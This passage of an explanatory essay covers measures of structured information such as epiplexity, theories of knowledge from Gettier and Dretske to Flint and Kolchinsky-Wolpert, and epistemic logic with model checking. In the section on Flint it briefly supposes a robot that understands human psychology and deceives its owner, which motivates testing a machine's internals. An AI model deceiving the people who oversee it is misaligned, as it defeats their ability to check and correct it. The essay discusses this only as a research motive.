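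Let k be 256 and n a million. There are at most 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, so the Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, the entropy of the seed. For observers limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that

n − 2 − nε(k) < H(output) ≤ n + c and S(output) ≤ c + nε(k)

where c is a constant. The time-bounded entropy is thus almost the full million bits, and the epiplexity is hardly more than a constant. (The theorem concerns what happens as k grows, so the figures are only an illustration.)

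The proof turns a good predictor into a test for randomness. Suppose a fast program saves at least t bits on some n-bit strings by giving each a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to 1, so there are at most 2^(n−t) such strings, and a truly random string is one of them with a probability of at most 2^−t. For the generator's output, that probability can be higher by at most ε(k), or the program could tell the generator from coin tosses. Adding up these bounds over all values of t shows that the program saves at most 1 + nε(k) bits on average. A program that treats every bit as a coin toss has a total length, counting both the program and its code for the data, of n plus a constant. The best program's total can't be larger, and its code for the data takes up nearly n bits, so almost nothing is left for the program's own length, which is the epiplexity.

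The result holds for a generator whose seed the observer doesn't know. If the seed were fixed, a short program could store the generator and the 256-bit seed and reproduce the output quickly. A pseudorandom string therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity even with a time limit. Epiplexity avoids this problem because it is defined for a source of data rather than a single string.

So a deterministic calculation has raised an observer's uncertainty from about 256 bits to about a million, which Shannon's theory rules out for an observer with unlimited computing power. In this case, all of the increase is noise. Finzi and colleagues ran experiments to investigate whether computation can also produce something worth learning.

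### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all programs that run within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and use the training run to estimate how much information each one absorbs. Counting the bits in the parameters would give far too high a figure, because a large network has all its parameters even when it has seen little data.

The simpler of their two methods is prequential coding. It encodes each new batch of data with the network's current predictions before the network trains on that batch, using a number of bits equal to the network's loss. Suppose five batches take 10, 7, 5, 4 and 4 bits, for a total of 30. The final network could encode each batch in 4 bits, for a total of 20. The difference, 10 bits, is the estimate of how much the network has learned. On a graph, it is the area between the loss curve and the curve's final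 level. The estimate is near zero for noise, because the loss never falls, and low for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls at once and then stays flat. Finzi and colleagues repeat this for many network sizes and amounts of training, and keep the run with the smallest total description length for each limit on computing power.

They acknowledge that the subtraction is a heuristic. Each of the two totals is only an upper limit on the shortest description, and the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit on anything. The argument also relies on a rule about Kolmogorov complexity that fails under a time limit. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has since given part of the argument a more rigorous basis, with a theorem that relates the excess coding cost to a description length for the trained parameters. But that length is measured relative to the range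 of parameters the training algorithm tends to produce, and is not the same as the length of a program that runs in time T.

Requential coding is the more rigorous method. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. A "student" network generates candidate examples for its own training, using random numbers that anyone can regenerate from a known seed. A "teacher" network, usually trained on the real data, selects one candidate, and the student trains on it. Only the index of the selected candidate is recorded, which takes few bits if the teacher and student already make similar predictions. Anyone with the list of indices can repeat the training and rebuild the student without the teacher, so the list is a genuine description of the student with a known running time. In the original comparison, the simpler method's estimate was typically several times larger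 than the one from requential coding. The two methods mostly ranked datasets similarly, and requential coding took 2 to 10 times as long.

### What the experiments found

Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to test whether simple calculations can produce structure. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The networks were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15 they soon predicted perfectly, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was zero. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short, so the length of the generating program is a poor guide to how much a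 limited observer can learn from its output.

A predictor may need abilities that the generating process lacks. A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit's name has to work backwards from the clues. Finzi and colleagues imitated this by running rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hiding up to five of the starting cells from the network. The loss settled at exactly one bit per hidden cell, the lowest possible value. Generating the data required no inference, but the computing needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Epiplexity also rose with each hidden cell.

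The order of the data matters too. In one experiment, some networks were trained on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, and others on the same games with the final position first. Both versions contain the same information by Shannon's measure. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict and raised both their epiplexity and their time-bounded entropy, except at small computing budgets. After further training on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks, the networks that had seen the position first were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

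Finzi and colleagues compared three kinds of natural data (web text, chess games and small images). They used 5 billion tokens of each, where a token is the unit that a network predicts at each step, and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, although the images had the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the images was random to the networks, mostly the exact values of pixels. Qiu and colleagues found the same order with their fuller method, and random and repetitive strings had less epiplexity than the images.

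They also derived a formula for epiplexity with unlimited computing power, assuming that loss keeps falling with more data along the curves earlier researchers had fitted. With their constants, a trillion tokens of text contain about 90 billion bits of epiplexity, or 11 gigabytes, compared with about 5 billion bits for images of 32 × 32 pixels. These figures use the simpler estimate, which tends to be too high.

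### Does more structure make better training data?

Finzi and colleagues suggest that if networks can reuse what they learn, data with high epiplexity should prepare them better for new tasks. They stress that this isn't guaranteed, because epiplexity measures how much structure the data has, not whether that structure is relevant to a task. It also doesn't measure truth, so a large collection of false reports about doors would still have plenty of structure if the falsehoods followed a pattern.

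Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two of the original researchers, tested the idea directly in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained small language models separately on five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven tasks. With only five points, this is weak evidence (p = 0.05). They then built a method that chooses training text for its expected gain in epiplexity. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on ten tasks was 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best existing method and 42.2% with no selection. For models about a tenth of that size, the new method and the existing one were nearly equal, at 39.5% and 39.4%.

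These gains are small, and the method maximizes a stand-in for epiplexity rather than epiplexity itself. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither way of estimating epiplexity naturally gives a signal that takes little compute and could steer training batch by batch. Su and colleagues leave open whether maximizing their stand-in also maximizes epiplexity.

*PRECOCIAL* (2026), which searches for programs that generate useful artificial training data, reports more mixed results. Across different sources of programs, models trained on data with more epiplexity tended to predict ordinary text better later (the rank correlation between epiplexity and prediction error was −0.64). But in two of three searches, a program from an early round had more epiplexity than the final program, even though the final program led to better models. On this evidence, epiplexity can be used to separate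 rich sources of data from poor ones, but it is not yet a reliable way to choose between similar candidates.

### What the number depends on

Epiplexity depends on the observer by design. With natural data, more computing power usually reveals more structure. But when Finzi and colleagues ran rule 54 for 64 steps, the epiplexity first rose with the computing budget and then dropped abruptly. Networks with a small budget had to learn many patterns that move and collide along the row. Above a certain budget, networks did better by calculating the intermediate rows one after another, which takes only the simple rule. A figure for how many bits of structure some data contain is therefore incomplete without the time limit.

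The estimates also depend on choices that aren't part of the definition. The definition covers all programs, but the experiments use one type of network, one family of training methods and a limited set of sizes. Finzi and colleagues think this is unlikely to change the ranking of datasets whose estimates are far apart, though it can certainly change the estimates themselves. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, despite having more parameters. Their code also never gets shorter during training, even if the network forgets something it learned early on. Re-encoding images into units that stand for larger visual features also raised the images' estimated epiplexity considerably.

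The amount of structure that has been proved to exist is much smaller than the amount estimated in experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the length of the data. For a million bits, the logarithm is about 20. The proof is a counting argument, so it doesn't identify any such source. No comparable proof supports the estimates of billions of bits for text. A training run can show that a network with a certain description length predicts the text well, but it can't rule out that a much shorter program would do as well in the same time.

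## When does information amount to knowledge?

A network can learn a lot of structure from false reports, so having learned it doesn't show that the network knows anything. Knowledge is factive, which means that only truths can be known. It also requires more than being right, since someone who correctly guesses that door A is locked doesn't know that it is.

The traditional analysis of knowledge excludes guesses by requiring good reasons. It holds that a person knows a statement when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), the philosopher Edmund Gettier described cases that meet all three conditions but don't seem to be knowledge.

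In one of Gettier's cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but it is true because of coins he has never counted. Gettier assumes only that people can be justified in believing something false and that valid deduction preserves justification. Smith's conclusion follows from his premises, so someone checking his logic would find no mistake, even though one premise is false and the conclusion is true by luck.

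### Dretske's definition

Fred Dretske proposed to replace justification with information, partly because he wanted to allow that frogs and dogs can know things. According to his *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal r carries the information that s is F when

p(s is F | r, k) = 1 and p(s is F | k) < 1

Here s might be door A and F the property of being locked, while k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Suppose a guard knows that exactly one of doors A and B is open. If a perfect sensor on B reads "open", the reading carries the information that A is locked. For a guard who lacks this knowledge, the same reading carries information only about B. The connection must also be lawful. If it is only by coincidence that C is locked whenever A is, a sensor on A carries no information about C.

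Dretske defines knowledge as belief that is caused or sustained by such information. Suppose a friend has agreed to announce herself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. You know she has arrived if this pattern convinces you, but not if any knock would have convinced you, even though she is there and gave the right signal.

This means Smith's belief is not knowledge. He can't have the information that Jones will get the job, since it is false, and nothing he saw or heard made it certain that the successful applicant has ten coins.

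Doors and sensors can illustrate two of Dretske's three reasons for demanding a probability of 1. Suppose that 0.9 were enough, that each door is equally likely to be locked or open, and that doors A and B have independent sensors, each right 90% of the time. If both sensors read "locked", each reading would carry the information that its own door is locked. But the probability that both doors are locked is only 0.81, so the guard would not have the information that both are. Now suppose a second device relays the reading from A and makes its own mistakes 10% of the time. When it shows "locked", the probability that A is locked is 0.82, so the information is lost even though each step in the chain meets the 0.9 threshold. Dretske thought this loss unacceptable, and called the rule against it the xerox principle.

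His remaining reason was that any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the link with knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you can't know from the contents of the bag alone that the ball is red.

### A sensor that is right 90% of the time

Take the sensor on A by itself. After a reading, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

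The door had 1 bit of entropy beforehand, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits. But a reading of "locked" raises the probability that A is locked only from 0.5 to 0.9. Dretske's test requires a probability of 1, so the reading never carries the information that A is locked. A guard who relies on this sensor therefore never knows that the door is locked, even when the reading is correct. Adding sensors of this kind doesn't help, because the probability stays below 1. If three independent sensors all read "locked", it is about 0.9986.

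A perfect sensor with crossed wires passes the test. If the wiring never changes, a display of "open" carries the information that A is locked, even though it misleads a guard who doesn't know about the wiring. Weststeijn reports that the logician Jon Barwise noticed this problem. Dretske's k covers what the receiver knows about the possible states of the source, but the receiver also needs to know how the signals depend on those states. For example, a doctor's words "You have the flu" won't inform a patient who doesn't understand English.

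### Is certainty too strict?

In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Patrick Suppes objected that real instruments never meet this standard. Geiger counters miss some particles and register others that aren't there, and physicists routinely report their measurements with a standard error. He thought it would be absurd to say that their experiments convey no information. Suppes also rejected the arguments from conjunction and copying. It is an ordinary fact about probability that two fairly certain claims are often less likely to both be true than either is alone. Information does decay as people pass it on, and he thought a theory should allow for this.

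Dretske had anticipated the general worry. The spring in a voltmeter could break, or a prankster could interfere with it, but engineers assume neither happens when they calculate what the meter transmits. If every conceivable failure counted, everything would be noise. Dretske called what they hold fixed "channel conditions" and argued that only relevant alternatives to them can lower the probability. He accepted that deciding what to hold fixed involves "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element", but found the same element in our ordinary concept of knowledge.

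This answer works for rare breakdowns but less well for common errors. Andrea Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), gives the example of children who ring a doorbell and run away. This happens often enough that a ringing bell doesn't guarantee a visitor. Similarly, the sensor on A is wrong one time in ten, so treating its errors as irrelevant would amount to assuming that it works. Even with a better instrument, anyone checking a claim to knowledge would have to find out which conditions were assumed to be fixed and whether they really were.

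Scarantino instead separates two quantities that Dretske's definition combines. The overall support that a signal gives to a state of affairs is simply the probability of that state after the signal, here 0.9. The incremental information is how much the signal has changed that probability, measured by

log₂ [p(s | r) / p(s)]

For a reading of "locked", this comes to log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits for A being locked and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.322 bits for A being open. Their average, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, is the familiar 0.531 bits. Dretske's own formula for single signals subtracts the average remaining uncertainty, whichever state is in question. It would therefore wrongly assign the reading the same 0.531 bits about A being locked and about A being open.

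The new measure accounts for imperfect instruments, but Scarantino explicitly gives up the requirement that information should yield knowledge. His theory doesn't specify a probability at which the guard begins to know. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990) argues that Dretske's account of knowledge is inadequate and that there seems to be no way to tighten it without bringing back some form of justification.

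### Knowledge as a physical fact

Dretske and Gettier assume that there is somebody who believes something. Alex Flint, an independent researcher, tried to do without this assumption in a series of posts, *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021). He asked what physical fact makes it true that knowledge is accumulating in some region of a closed system. He explained his practical reasons in the comments on the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*. If a robot vacuum cleaner had acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, its owner might want to switch it off. The owner could not find out reliably by asking the robot, because a machine that understood people might also deceive them. Flint therefore wanted a way to test for knowledge by examining a machine's internals directly.

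A paper map resembles the coast it shows, but a computer can store the same map as zeros and ones, which look nothing like the coast. This counts against the proposal that a region gains knowledge as it comes to resemble its surroundings.

Mutual information doesn't depend on the form of the record. To measure it, one would set up the system many times with an object in different places and see how well the state of the region predicts the object's position. The state of a computer that finds the object with its camera and stores the position would predict it well. So would the state of the computer's casing, because the light that enters the camera also strikes the casing and alters it very slightly, for example by exciting electrons. If knowledge is defined as mutual information, even a rock accumulates a great deal of it.

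Flint next considered counting only information in a "digital abstraction layer". In a memory chip, a huge number of electron arrangements all count as a 1. Someone who knows all the ones and zeros in a computer can predict the next ones and zeros without knowing where each electron is. A grouping of physical states that allows such predictions is a digital abstraction layer. The faint marks on the casing aren't part of such a layer, so they no longer count. But a video camera that records everything does count, and it would score higher than a person who watched and understood the same scenes. If a computer condensed the footage into a useful model, its mutual information with the scene could not rise, because of the data processing inequality. Usable information could rise, but somebody would first have to choose the predictors.

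The last proposal, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, is based on what a system does. A go-kart that uses a camera to plan its way round a right-hand bend, for example, has already partly committed to turning right when it enters the bend. If we freeze the world at that moment and replace the bend with a left-hand one, the kart will do worse than if it had approached a left-hand bend normally. A cruder kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects its course. The swap makes no difference to this kart, even if it carries a hard drive full of sensor data. The proposal therefore measures knowledge by the loss in performance, a test that the casing and the video recorder fail.

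In Flint's counterexample, a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone can use the map. Nobody's actions depended on it, so by this test there was no knowledge on board, although it seems strange to deny that there was any. This gap is serious for Flint's purposes because the test could also miss knowledge that a machine conceals.

Some commenters thought the counterexamples proved less than Flint supposed. One suggested that the map on the ship counts as knowledge because we expect that somebody could read it. Another replied that somebody could also retrieve the kart's hard drive, so we should judge the two cases the same way. This commenter proposed separating how much knowledge a region contains from how easily a particular agent can access it. The map and the hard drive would then differ because sensor data takes more computation to use.

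In the discussion of Flint's opening post, a commenter called duck_master defended mutual information, arguing that the rock does know about human affairs because someone who examined it particle by particle for long enough could work them out. On this view, what an object knows depends on the level of detail at which we describe it, so the rock knows nothing about people when described as an ordinary object with a chemical composition and some large cracks. Another commenter questioned whether the casing holds so much information, since the marks left by one object are mostly lost in noise if we are uncertain about everything else that has struck it.

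Flint replied to duck_master that he was looking for knowledge a machine could act on. Videos of people on the robot's hard drive would bother him less than a model of their psychology, even if the videos contained all the data needed to build that model. duck_master then suggested that knowledge is actionable when its representation is simple enough for an agent to use easily. Cryptographic hashes, short codes that nobody can feasibly reverse, would fail this test even if a computer stored one for everything it observed. The two now largely agreed about the cases but differed over which of them to call knowledge. How simple the representation must be still depends on the agent and its goal. Flint found none of the four proposals satisfactory and concluded that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

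### Information that a system needs to survive

If usefulness depends on a goal, a definition of useful information has to specify that goal. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert chose continued existence, which they considered intrinsic to an organism. They count information about the environment as semantic only if the system would be worse at maintaining itself without it.

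They start with a joint probability distribution p(x₀, y₀) over the states of a system and its environment, and let both run until some later time τ. They then measure the system's "viability", for which they use its negative entropy:

V = −H(X_τ)

They measure viability by low entropy because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange an organism's atoms make a living organism, so a system with high entropy is probably not in one of those states. Next they imagine scrambling the correlations between system and environment by replacing p(x₀, y₀) with p(x₀)p(y₀), as if each system had been moved to a randomly chosen environment. They run the process again and see how far viability falls.

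In one of their examples, a system's food is in one of two equally likely places. The system starts with perfect information about which place, along with 1,000 bits about its surroundings that don't affect its survival. To put invented numbers on the outcome, suppose that a system that eats always ends up in the same state, while one that starves ends up in any of eight equally likely states. With the information intact, every system eats and the final entropy is 0. If the information is scrambled, half of them go to the wrong place and the final entropy is 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5 bits, so viability falls by 2.5 bits.

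This shows that some of the 1,001 bits mattered, but not which ones. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider partial scrambles, in which the system can no longer distinguish certain states of the environment. They look for the scramble that preserves the least mutual information while leaving viability unchanged. In this example, that scramble preserves only the 1 bit about where the food is, so the system has 1 bit of semantic information and 1,000 meaningless bits. Information can also be harmful. A mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it would survive better if its information were scrambled.

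Rocks swapped between fields crumble at much the same rate as before, so the information that light has imprinted on them contributes almost nothing to their survival. This removes Flint's counterexample of the rock, but the same reasoning creates another problem. Swapping two perfect door sensors doesn't make either wear out sooner, so none of the 1 bit of mutual information that each had with its door was semantic. The computer that found the object with its camera gets the same score as its casing, unless its survival depends on finding the object. The map on the doomed ship also provides no semantic information if the ship would have sunk anyway.

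One remedy is to replace survival with a task. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* describes this adaptation for artificial cells that aren't alive, such as cells that respond to a chemical signal by producing a toxin against cancer. The door sensor could likewise be scored on whether it sounds an alarm when the door opens. But then the engineer has supplied the goal, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert had hoped to avoid. They concede that even in their version the scientist chooses the viability function, the time limit, and the boundary between system and environment. They argue that survival, unlike most goals, makes sense for any physical system and is needed to achieve almost anything else.

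### Objective information theory

A group around Jianfeng Xu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University has tried to cover all kinds of information with one definition. *Objective Information Theory* (2013) introduced a six-part model of information and nine measures based on it. *Information Systems Dynamics* (2021) revised the theory and mentioned an earlier worked example about air traffic control. Xu then extended the theory to machine learning in *Information Science Principles of Machine Learning* (2025).

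The definition treats information as a mapping with six components:

I = (o, T_h, S_o, c, T_m, S_c)

For a door sensor, o is the door, T_h is the time when it is locked, and S_o is its state, "A is locked". The carrier c is the display, T_m is the time of the reading, and S_c is the state of the display. The state of the door must cause the state of the display, so a coincidence doesn't count. Xu represents states as sets of logical formulas and calls information "recoverable" if each state of the carrier corresponds to exactly one state of the thing it is about. A sensor with crossed wires therefore still carries recoverable information.

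These sets of formulas have to be consistent, but that doesn't make them true of the outside world. Xu allows o to be something in a person's mind, such as a designer's plan for a neural network. Recovering the plan from the network would also recover any mistakes the designer made in it.

The 2025 paper has theorems about interpretability, ethical safety and generalization error (how much worse a model does on new data). Xu calls a model interpretable for a given input and output if some formal system can describe the model, the input and the output, with a one-to-one mapping between each description and the thing it describes. According to the abstract, interpretability is equivalent to recoverability, but the theorem shows only that a model is interpretable if the information is recoverable and a common formal system expresses it.

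A corollary shows that this requirement is weak, since every model that turns an input into an output is interpretable in some formal system. A description of the model's own states is enough. Xu acknowledges that even experts may be unable to understand the logic of such a system, and says the real task is to translate it into a clearer one. The theorem doesn't provide a way to do this.

Xu's safety theorem applies to a rule written as a formula and a finite set of statements that a model might output. Suppose the rule is "B is locked", and the statements are "A is locked" and "if A is locked, B is open". Each statement is compatible with the rule, but together they contradict it, so the model may output only one of them. Xu proves that the set always has a largest subset that doesn't contradict the rule, and proposes that the model replace everything else with a safety notice. This example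 has two such subsets, and the theorem doesn't determine whether the model should keep the true statement or the false one.

Xu describes the procedure as a constructive algorithm, but it relies on finding which combinations of statements entail a violation. That can't always be done in first-order logic, or in the richer logic Xu uses, unless there are only finitely many situations to check.

The paper's abstract lists definitions and theorems, but no experiments. The paper's neural network example restates the parameters, layers and training step in the theory's notation, without measuring anything in a trained network. Xu defines noisy information as a mapping that loses some of the original state and adds something else. But the machine learning framework assumes no noise, so it doesn't yet cover a sensor that is right 90% of the time.

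## How does logic define what a machine knows?

Logicians usually define knowledge without asking what caused a belief or whether anyone can justify it. They ask which possible worlds an agent's information leaves open, where an agent may be a person, a program or a sensor. The approach comes from *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) by Jaakko Hintikka, who later wrote about the scandal of deduction. In his notation, Kp means that the agent knows that p:

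Kp is true in world w if and only if p is true in every world that the agent cannot rule out when it is in w

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. Her hen never stops clucking, and the dog never barks. Suppose the hen is in the yard and the dog is not. Two worlds fit what Zoe hears, one with only the hen and one with both animals. The hen is there in both, so Zoe knows there is a hen. She doesn't know there is no dog, although this is true. K also applies to statements that already contain K. Zoe would know about the hen in either world, so she knows that she knows there is a hen.

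### Four principles of knowledge

Logicians call the worlds that an agent in w can't rule out "accessible" from w. Each of the main principles of knowledge corresponds to a condition on which worlds are accessible from which:

| Principle | Formula | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Kp → p | Every world is accessible from itself |
| Distribution | K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq) | None |
| Positive introspection | Kp → KKp | If v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w |
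| Negative introspection | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | If v and u are both accessible from w, then u is accessible from v |

The truth principle, which hardly anyone disputes, makes knowledge factive, meaning that an agent can know only what is true. A guard who is sure that an open door is locked has ruled out the actual world, so logicians describe his state with a separate operator, B, for belief.

Distribution holds no matter which worlds are accessible, because q is true in every world where p and p → q are both true. So anyone who rejects it has to change the definition of K itself.

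Hintikka accepted positive introspection, but the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues against it for knowledge from slightly inexact observation. Suppose a guard estimates the size of a crowd by eye and can't rule out any number within 10 of the actual one. If there are 115 people, he knows that there are at least 100, because the smallest number he can't rule out is 105. But if there were 105, he wouldn't know this, because he couldn't rule out 95. So he knows that there are at least 100 people without knowing that he knows it.

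Negative introspection is the most controversial of the four, and Hintikka rejected it. He counted a situation as accessible if the agent knows at least as much in it as it does now. For a guard who has checked only door A, a situation in which he has also checked B is accessible, but once he has checked B, the situation in which he had checked only A is not. So one situation can be accessible from another without the reverse holding, which truth and negative introspection together rule out.

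Voorbraak showed in 1993 that negative introspection also makes it impossible to mistakenly believe that you know something, if agents believe whatever they know and their beliefs are consistent. Suppose a guard believes he knows that A is locked, but the display has misled him and he doesn't know it. By negative introspection, he knows that he doesn't know it, so he also believes that he doesn't. His beliefs are then inconsistent, which contradicts the second assumption. People do make this mistake, so a logic that combines negative introspection with these two assumptions can't describe an overconfident agent.

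Many computer scientists nevertheless accept all four principles, which together give a logic called S5. The principles hold if accessibility divides the worlds into separate groups, so that an agent in one world can't rule out any other world in the same group. For a machine, there is a natural way to form these groups.

### The states of a machine

*Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, popularized a model called an interpreted system. At each moment, every machine in the system and the environment around them has a local state. A run is one complete history of these states, and the system consists of all the runs that could occur. A machine in a given local state knows a statement p if p is true at every moment, in every run, when the machine is in that state.

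Take the perfect sensor on door A. Its local state is the reading on its display, and the environment is the state of the three doors, which gives eight reachable situations:

| Display | Doors |
|---|---|
| "locked" | LLL, LLO, LOL, LOO |
| "open" | OLL, OLO, OOL, OOO |

If all three doors are locked, the display reads "locked", as it would in LLO, LOL and LOO. Door A is locked in all four situations, so K(A is locked) holds. Door B is open in two of them, so K(B is locked) fails, even though B is in fact locked.

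By the same definition, the sensor knows that it doesn't know that B is locked, since K(B is locked) is false in all four situations. Yet its two-reading display contains nothing about door B or the sensor's own ignorance. The designer ascribes this knowledge to the machine by comparing the situations in which it would be in the same state. The machine need not represent what it "knows" or use it.

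The sensor with crossed wires also passes the test, since K(A is locked) holds whenever the sensor shows "open". Under this definition, a guard who reads the display knows that A is locked, even though he believes that it is open. K therefore describes what someone who understood the whole system could work out from the agent's local state, which may differ from what the agent concludes.

What a machine knows also depends on which situations the designer counts as reachable. Suppose a mechanical interlock keeps B locked whenever A is open, so OOL and OOO can't occur. When the display reads "open", only OLL and OLO remain, so the sensor on A knows that B is locked. If the interlock can jam, the sensor doesn't know this. The sensor that is right 90% of the time doesn't meet this definition of knowledge, just as it didn't meet Dretske's, because either reading can be wrong.

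The designer must also decide what the local state includes. *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* describes it as all the information the agent has access to, and notes that it need not record the agent's earlier states. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) suggests, as a rule of thumb, including the information that the agent may use when deciding what to do. Suppose a camera looks at door A and then at door B, and neither door changes. If its local state is only the current picture, it knows only about door B, but if it also stores the first picture, it knows about both.

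This definition of knowledge is both very strict and very generous when applied to a language model. Suppose the local state is the text the model has received. If a user types "door A is locked", the model knows that A is locked only if nobody could have typed the same text while the door was unlocked, which is rarely the case. But the model also counts as knowing every theorem of mathematics, because theorems are true in all situations.

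### Logical omniscience

Under this definition, every agent knows every logical truth, because whatever is true in all worlds is true in the worlds the agent can't rule out. By distribution, the agent also knows everything that follows from what it knows. This is called logical omniscience, and it is the same idealization that Carnap and Bar-Hillel made for their ideal receiver.

Logical omniscience is a problem wherever security depends on limits to computing power. The eavesdropper who intercepts the guard's encrypted message about door A "knows" whether the door is locked, because only one answer fits the message, even if working it out would take him millions of years. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, mention attackers who can't factor a large number as a case the standard definition can't handle. They also describe networks in which computers can act as early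 as possible only if they know things that no fast algorithm can work out unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

Hintikka saw the problem in 1962. He wrote that someone who knows p may not know q, even if q follows from p, because they may not see the connection. He first responded by changing the terminology. He called it "indefensible" for a person to deny something that follows from what they know, and he thought that a rational person who denied it would be open to correction. Critics objected that calling a statement indefensible places the fault in the statement, when the real problem is the person's limited ability to reason. On Hintikka's reading, K describes what is implicit in an agent's knowledge, which the agent may be unable to work out.

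### Repairs and their costs

Awareness logic adds a list of the statements that the agent is aware of. The agent knows p if p is true in every accessible world and is also on the list. A guard can then know that A is locked, and that C is locked if A is, without knowing that C is locked, because "C is locked" isn't on his list. But somebody has to supply the list, and the definition doesn't limit what it contains, so it could include "A and B are locked" but leave out "B and A are locked".

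Algorithmic knowledge instead gives the agent an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" to any statement, and the agent knows the statements that get a "Yes". The eavesdropper's fast program would answer "?" to a question about the door, so he doesn't know whether it is locked. This definition seems closest to how a machine works. But an algorithm that always answered "Yes" would "know" everything, contradictions included. Halpern and Pucella therefore single out sound algorithms, which answer "Yes" only if the statement is true in every world the agent considers possible, and "No" only if it is false in at least one. Someone has to prove that an algorithm is sound, and the proof uses the ordinary definition of K.

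Another repair, which Hintikka himself adopted in the 1970s, lets the agent consider impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail. Someone who hasn't done the multiplication can consider a world in which 17 × 19 is not 323. An impossible world is a list of the statements that count as true there.

This repair, which allows impossible worlds, breaks the laws of probability. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.4 to a world where A is locked, 0.4 to a world where it isn't, and 0.2 to an impossible world where both statements are true. "A is locked" and "A is not locked" then each have probability 0.6, for a total of 1.2. The only rule left is that a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Awareness logic has the opposite problem, since two equivalent statements always get the same probability, even if the agent hasn't noticed they are equivalent.

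In their most general forms, these repairs remove much more than omniscience. For any finite set of statements, there is a model in which the agent knows exactly those statements. The proof for awareness logic lets the agent rule out every world, including the actual one. Any statement is then trivially true in all the remaining worlds, because there are none, so the awareness list alone determines what the agent knows. As a result, none of the four principles holds in general. If the agent may never rule out the actual world, the truth principle holds again for awareness and impossible worlds, but Halpern and Pucella prove that no other general law of knowledge does.

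Justification logic, which the logician Sergei Artemov and others developed, makes reasons part of the notation. Instead of Kp it uses t:p, which means that t is a reason for p. Its central rule combines reasons:

s:(p → q) → (t:p → (s·t):q)

Suppose t is the reading of the sensor on A, and s is the plan of an interlock that keeps C locked whenever A is locked. Then t is a reason for "A is locked", s is a reason for "if A is locked, C is locked", and the combination s·t is a reason for "C is locked". An inspector can see from s·t, but not from K(C is locked), that the conclusion depends on both the reading and the plan, so he can examine each.

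Some omniscience remains. If the logic also supplies reasons for all logical truths, the agent has a reason for everything that follows from what it has reasons for. But the reason for a remote consequence may be a very long expression, and the designer can credit the agent only with conclusions whose reasons are short enough. The designer chooses this cut-off, as with the awareness list. The notation also doesn't show whether a reason is good. Versions of the logic for knowledge add the axiom t:p → p, which assumes that anything with a reason is true. That assumption can be false if t is a reading from a faulty sensor.

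### Checking a claim to knowledge

If a system has finitely many states, a program can search all of them to find out what a machine knows. This is epistemic model checking. The program takes a model of the system and a formula, and works out in which states the formula is true. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, describe the procedure for Kp:

1. Find the reachable states where p is false.
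2. Add every reachable state in which the machine has the same local state as in one of those.
3. Kp is true in the reachable states that are left.

For the sensor on door A and the statement "A is locked", the first step finds OLL, OLO, OOL and OOO. The display reads "open" in these states and no others, so the second step adds nothing. This leaves the four states where A is locked, so the sensor always knows when A is locked.

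For "B is locked", the first step finds LOL, LOO, OOL and OOO. The display reads "locked" in two of these and "open" in the other two, so the second step adds all the remaining states. No states are left, so the sensor on A never knows that B is locked.

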